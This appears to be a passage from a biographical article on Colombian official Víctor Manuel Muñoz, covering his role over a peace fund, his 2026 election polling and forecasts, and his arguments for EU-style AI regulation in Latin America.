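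The decree gave authority over the fund's spending to DAPRE's director for the post-conflict, or to another senior official chosen by the head of DAPRE. This power to choose an official was probably more important under Muñoz, because the department no longer had a post-conflict directorate. The decree did not give him an automatic seat on the fund's board or the right to approve projects by himself, but the president was free to choose the board's members and could have appointed him.

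On 15 November 2021, the Colombian news site La Silla Vacía published an article whose headline translates as "The powerful peace chequebook that Víctor Muñoz manages from the Casa de Nariño", the presidential palace. *Víctor Manuel Muñoz* cites this headline. The word "chequebook" fits his power to choose who authorised spending, but it fits less well with the board's power over projects and the agencies' control of the work. The headline claims that he had influence over money and does not accuse him of misusing it.

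The fund's board must appoint an internationally recognised auditing firm and send the president regular public reports. Colombia's comptroller general also audits the fund's public money. The Contraloría General de la República's *Informe auditoría intersectorial de cumplimiento al Fondo Colombia en Paz* (2021) covers 10 of the fund's 16 sub-accounts for the year to 30 June 2021. Muñoz directed DAPRE for just under five of those months. The auditors addressed their conclusions to Juan Carlos Mahecha, the fund's executive director, and to the manager of the trust consortium that held the money.

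## Business, research and public positions on AI since 2022

After leaving the Presidency in August 2022, Muñoz returned to business and took on several research and board posts. His profiles don't give starting dates for them. The earliest firm evidence for three of the posts is publisher Planeta's author note for Muñoz's *IA más allá de los algoritmos* (2024). According to the note, by September 2024 he had founded Argia Green, Tech & Economics, reportedly a consulting firm, and was affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR).

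The Berkman Klein Center now lists him as a partner at Argia and an operating partner at EWA Capital, a Latin American venture capital fund. Operating partners usually help a fund's portfolio companies run and grow, while other partners choose the investments. EWA practises "gender-lens" investing, meaning it considers how a company employs or serves women. Muñoz also sits on the boards of SmartData & Automation and the Universidad Jorge Tadeo Lozano, a university in Bogotá, and chairs the board of Fundación I+D. The short 2024 author note mentions none of these posts, so they may be more recent, or the note may have left them out.

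Muñoz remains close to Duque, the president he served, through Fundación I+D. Duque and his wife, María Juliana Ruiz, lead the foundation, according to *Hay que tener cuidado al usar la inteligencia artificial como un psicólogo* (2026), an article in the Colombian news magazine Semana.

Muñoz's research posts are looser affiliations. As a faculty associate at Berkman Klein, he is an outside expert who takes part in the centre's work, not a Harvard professor. ECFR takes no collective positions, so its fellows express their own views. Muñoz has a financial interest in how governments regulate AI because he is an investor and a director of technology companies, though the stricter rules he recommends would not obviously benefit him.

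### Guarumo's polls for the 2026 election

Guarumo, which Muñoz co-founded, again worked with EcoAnalítica to poll the 2026 presidential race. Guarumo's early surveys had used messaging apps, but interviewers now visited people at home and showed them cards with the candidates' photographs. The firms chose municipalities, blocks, households and adults at random, following a 2025 law on polling.

*El Tiempo* commissioned and paid for the March poll, Guarumo and EcoAnalítica's *Elecciones Presidencia de la República 2026* (2026). The two firms paid for the April, May and June polls themselves. For their last poll before the first round, they surveyed 3,787 people in 85 municipalities between 11 and 19 May. They reported a margin of error of 2.2 points, which covers only chance variation in who was sampled.

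The three leading candidates were Iván Cepeda, from Petro's left-wing coalition; Abelardo de la Espriella, a right-wing lawyer and businessman; and Paloma Valencia of the Democratic Centre, Duque's party.

| Candidate | January | February | March | April | May | Result, 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iván Cepeda | 33.6% | 31.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% | 37.1% | 40.9% |
| Abelardo de la Espriella | 18.2% | 22.6% | 20.2% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 43.7% |
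| Paloma Valencia | 6.9% | 10.0% | 19.9% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 6.9% |

The results for Cepeda and De la Espriella come from the *Declaración preliminar* (2026) of the European Union's election observers (MOE UE), and Valencia's come from the consultancy Kreab (2026).

Guarumo's May poll gave the two right-wing candidates a combined 49.2%, close to the 50.6% they received, but it underestimated De la Espriella by 16 points and overestimated Valencia by almost 15. Many of Valencia's supporters may have switched to De la Espriella in the last twelve days, when they could see that he was ahead of her. Colombian law bans publishing polls in the final week, so such a late shift would have been hard to see.

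Other pollsters made similar mistakes. Freixes reported in *Colombian Presidential Election Results* (2026) that most polls had shown Cepeda in first place for months. Guarumo's rival Invamer also had Valencia at 19.8% in April, which weakens any suspicion that Guarumo favoured her because Muñoz chairs the foundation of a former president from her party. It is unclear whether Muñoz still owns part of Guarumo or has any say in how it conducts its surveys, although he still comments on them as its co-founder. El Cronista reported, for example, that he told the press in March that Cepeda had risen because Cepeda's party had won the elections to Congress.

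### His forecast for 31 May

After the April poll, Muñoz told *El Tiempo* that no candidate was near the 50% needed to win in the first round and that Cepeda had no chance of reaching it, even on other pollsters' figures. The political scientist Miguel Ángel Herrera Zgaib called this tendentious in *Intelectuales, ética periodística, y sondeos. Parte X*, a left-leaning column in Sur. He noted that Invamer had Cepeda at 44.3% and argued that undecided voters could take him past 50%.

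Muñoz was right, since De la Espriella came closest with 43.7%. The forecast was fairly safe, because Cepeda needed almost 6 more points on Invamer's figures and 12 on Guarumo's. Muñoz did not foresee who would come closest, because Guarumo still had De la Espriella 14 points behind Cepeda when Muñoz spoke.

He also argued that Cepeda had a solid left-wing base but might struggle to win votes beyond it in a runoff. The April survey by Guarumo and EcoAnalítica partly supported this, with 42.2% of respondents saying they would never vote for Cepeda, against 17.9% for De la Espriella. Cepeda narrowly lost the runoff on 21 June, by 49.66% to 48.70%, or about 250,000 votes. Cepeda gained almost 8 points between the rounds and De la Espriella gained 6, so Cepeda was able to attract considerably more new voters than Muñoz's remarks suggested.

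Guarumo picked the right winner of the runoff. In May it had De la Espriella ahead by 43.6% to 40.0%, while Invamer's poll, published the same day, gave a conflicting result for the second round, as Freixes wrote in *Latest Colombia Polls Offer Conflicting Predictions on Runoff Winner* (2026). In June Guarumo and EcoAnalítica put him at 52.6% and Cepeda at 45.0%. The 7.6-point lead was far too wide. Respondents' reported first-round votes were very close to the real result, so the error probably did not come from oversampling De la Espriella's earlier supporters. Turnout rose from 57.9% to 63.6% between the rounds, and the poll may have misjudged the new voters.

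Muñoz does not appear to have held a post under President De la Espriella. In September 2026 the president chose David Vélez, co-founder of the digital bank Nu, as an unpaid adviser on AI (Murcia, 2026, *David Vélez será asesor ad honorem del Gobierno*). De la Espriella said one aim was a "smaller, efficient and modern" state. A month later, Semana described Muñoz only as DAPRE's former director and an expert on AI.

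### The case for European help

In *Operation regulation*, a short article published by ECFR on 1 August 2024, Muñoz argued that AI already harms elections in Latin America and that the region lacks the rules and institutions to respond. He argued that the European Union has a model to offer and reasons to care, and that it should help Latin American governments regulate AI.

Most of his evidence for the harm comes from deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or images made with AI. In Colombia's 2023 regional elections, fact-checkers such as ColombiaCheck struggled to disprove fake recordings before they did damage. In Argentina that year, a fake audio clip targeted the presidential candidate Patricia Bullrich. In Mexico, another imitated Claudia Sheinbaum admitting to electoral fraud and criticising the president, who was her ally.

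He also described how campaigns use AI to send different messages to small groups of voters, and how they spread falsehoods through bots and "cyborgs", accounts that a person and a program run together. He cited Costa Rica's 2022 election, in which fake accounts produced over 11% of social media posts, and between 19% and 21% in the weeks before the vote.

These examples show that such material was common, but not that it changed how people voted. The Costa Rican figure is also weak evidence about AI, because people can run fake accounts by hand or with simple software, and the election took place before generative AI was widely used.

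Colombia's 2026 election has since made the claim about scale much stronger. The EU observers (MOE UE) found that people often spread false stories about the leading candidates through AI-generated images, audio and video. Within about two months, they found, AI had also become a normal way to produce campaign advertisements cheaply and in large numbers. They described the use of AI and deepfakes in the runoff as unprecedented. But they did not estimate the effect on votes, and many of the AI advertisements they described were ordinary campaigning.

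Muñoz wrote that political actors in Latin America could spread falsehoods "with impunity". He blamed unstable governments, polarisation, corruption and poor digital literacy, especially among women and rural people. The observers partly agree with him about Colombia, which has no specific law on social media in elections and relies on general advertising and campaign finance rules and on resolutions of its electoral council. They disagree with him about the institutions, at least those that run elections. They found the 2026 count transparent and fast, and described the country's democratic institutions as solid.

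Weak institutions are also a problem for his conclusion, because a government too unstable or corrupt to write its own AI law will probably struggle to enforce one modelled on Europe's. Muñoz answers that the EU should also offer technical assistance, joint research and training for officials. That could help a regulator that lacks experts, but it would do little to stop politicians from ignoring the regulator.

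The European model he had in mind was the AI Act, which entered into force the day his article appeared. The act bans a few uses of AI and places heavier duties on systems that pose greater risks. Most of those duties did not yet apply, so nobody knew how well they would work. The act also only partly addresses the harms he described. It requires labels on deepfakes and classes AI systems meant to influence voters as high-risk, but the EU deals with fake accounts and targeted political advertising mainly through laws he did not mention, such as the Digital Services Act.

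He gave Europe several reasons to help. Instability in Latin America leads to migration, disrupted trade and security threats. EU companies also had €680 billion of direct investment in Latin America and the Caribbean in 2022, and he named the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica as a business that needs predictable rules. He expected the planned trade agreement between the EU and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, to make shared standards more useful. He also wrote that the EU had to extend its principles beyond its borders to remain a leader in regulation.

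These are all reasons for Europe to act, but they don't show whether Latin America would gain from following European rules. The article hardly discusses what those rules would cost the region's companies and regulators.

Muñoz's position had moved some way from the policy he helped coordinate in 2019, which required regulators to show evidence before restricting AI. His article mentions neither that policy nor the ethical framework that followed it. He had good reason to change his position, because by 2024 he had more evidence of harm. He was also writing about elections, a narrower problem than AI as a whole.

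### Rules on the region's own terms

The Argentine economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati is more wary of foreign models. In the mid-2025 article *Regulating AI on Latin America's Terms*, he warned that Latin America could become "a regulatory colony of Silicon Valley and Brussels". He wanted governments to learn from foreign frameworks but adapt them to local needs, and thought they had little time to do so.

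Levy Yeyati (2025) shares Muñoz's view that AI needs rules. In *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, he argued that well-designed regulation encourages companies to adopt AI. He compared several models, including the EU's single law for all sectors and the United States' separate rules for each sector. The paper builds on a framework from the Inter-American Development Bank, one of two regional banks that Muñoz had suggested as channels for cooperation with Europe.

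Muñoz also wrote that each country would have to fit the guidelines to its own laws and priorities, so his position is closer to Levy Yeyati's than the talk of colonies suggests. Muñoz would take the European law as the main inspiration and ask Europe to help apply it, while Levy Yeyati would start with what the region needs from AI, including growth, and borrow from several places.

Levy Yeyati has the better argument about designing a general AI law. Latin American countries mostly use AI that foreign companies build, and their regulators have less money and fewer specialists than Europe's. A law that works in Europe could create paperwork in Latin America that only large companies can afford. However, Muñoz's approach has a practical advantage. A small country has little power over a global technology company by itself, and a company that already follows European rules can follow similar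 ones elsewhere at a lower cost.

Cooperation within the region could give governments some of the same bargaining power without tying them to Europe. In *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, Levy Daniel (2025) recommended such cooperation and frameworks that suit local conditions. Muñoz also wanted regional standards, but he expected the partnership with Europe to help produce them.

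Deslandes (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the International Bar Association, that Latin America was following the EU's approach to AI, though many countries were still deciding whether to follow Europe, the United States or neither. Chile had an AI bill before its Congress and had led the development of Latam-GPT, an open-source language model trained on Latin American data.

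### Colombia's AI bill

Colombia's main attempt at an AI law began under Petro, when the science and ICT ministries sent Congress a bill numbered 043 of 2025 in the Senate and 324 in the House. Like the European law, it sorted AI systems by risk, and it required impact assessments for high-risk systems. It would also have created a national AI authority and a council of expert advisers. Other chapters covered research, training, jobs and international agreements.

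The bill's committee sponsors recommended it for a first debate on 3 December 2025, in the Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate* (2025). In March 2026 the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia, a discussion group run by two Bogotá universities, sent Congress detailed comments titled *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026). The group counted 28 pending bills on AI and proposed new articles to protect democracy and elections, the subject that had worried Muñoz most in 2024.

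There is no sign that the bill has become law, and it has probably lapsed. Congress shelves an ordinary bill that does not pass its first debate before the legislative year ends on 20 June. The group also said the subject might need a statutory law, the kind that regulates fundamental rights. That would have been harder still, because Congress has to pass a statutory law within a single legislative year. If the bill did lapse, someone will have to introduce a new one in the Congress that took its seats in July 2026. De la Espriella became president that August.

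### Books and the warning about AI as a psychologist

Muñoz's first book on AI came out on 11 September 2024. Planeta lists it as *IA más allá de los algoritmos* ("AI beyond algorithms"), though the title sometimes appears as *Inteligencia artificial: más allá de los algoritmos*. The book introduces general readers to the history of AI, its basic principles and its uses in business and public services. According to the publisher's summary, Muñoz also examines AI's risks and benefits and calls for strong ethical frameworks for developing and applying it.

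The Berkman Klein Center credits him with a second book, *Green Code: AI + Energy*. Its publisher and year are unconfirmed, but it probably appeared after September 2024, because the author note from that month does not mention it. The title fits his work at Argia and could refer to AI's electricity use, the use of AI to manage energy, or both.

By October 2026 he was also speaking about mental health. He led a panel on social media, AI and wellbeing at HumanaMENTE, a forum organised by the foundation whose board he chairs. In an interview there about the risks to young people, Muñoz told Semana that AI could be a good tool for emotional support, but that people should be very careful about using it as if it were a psychologist. He said that everyone uses social media, so the useful questions are how long people should spend connected and how it affects their daily lives.

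Muñoz's warning is moderate, and there are good reasons for it. A psychologist has training, professional duties and a way to get help in an emergency. A chatbot has none of these, but it can sound just as understanding and may agree with a user who needs to hear something else. Muñoz did not call for a ban, and in his remarks he did not specify how a parent or regulator should separate support from therapy.

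In his published work and interviews, Muñoz discusses disinformation, manipulation of voters, loss of privacy, bias in data and, more recently, harm to mental health. He appears not to have written about loss of control, the danger that people could become unable to correct or stop advanced AI systems that act against their wishes. Neither the ECFR article nor Planeta's summary of the 2024 book mentions it, though the book itself may.
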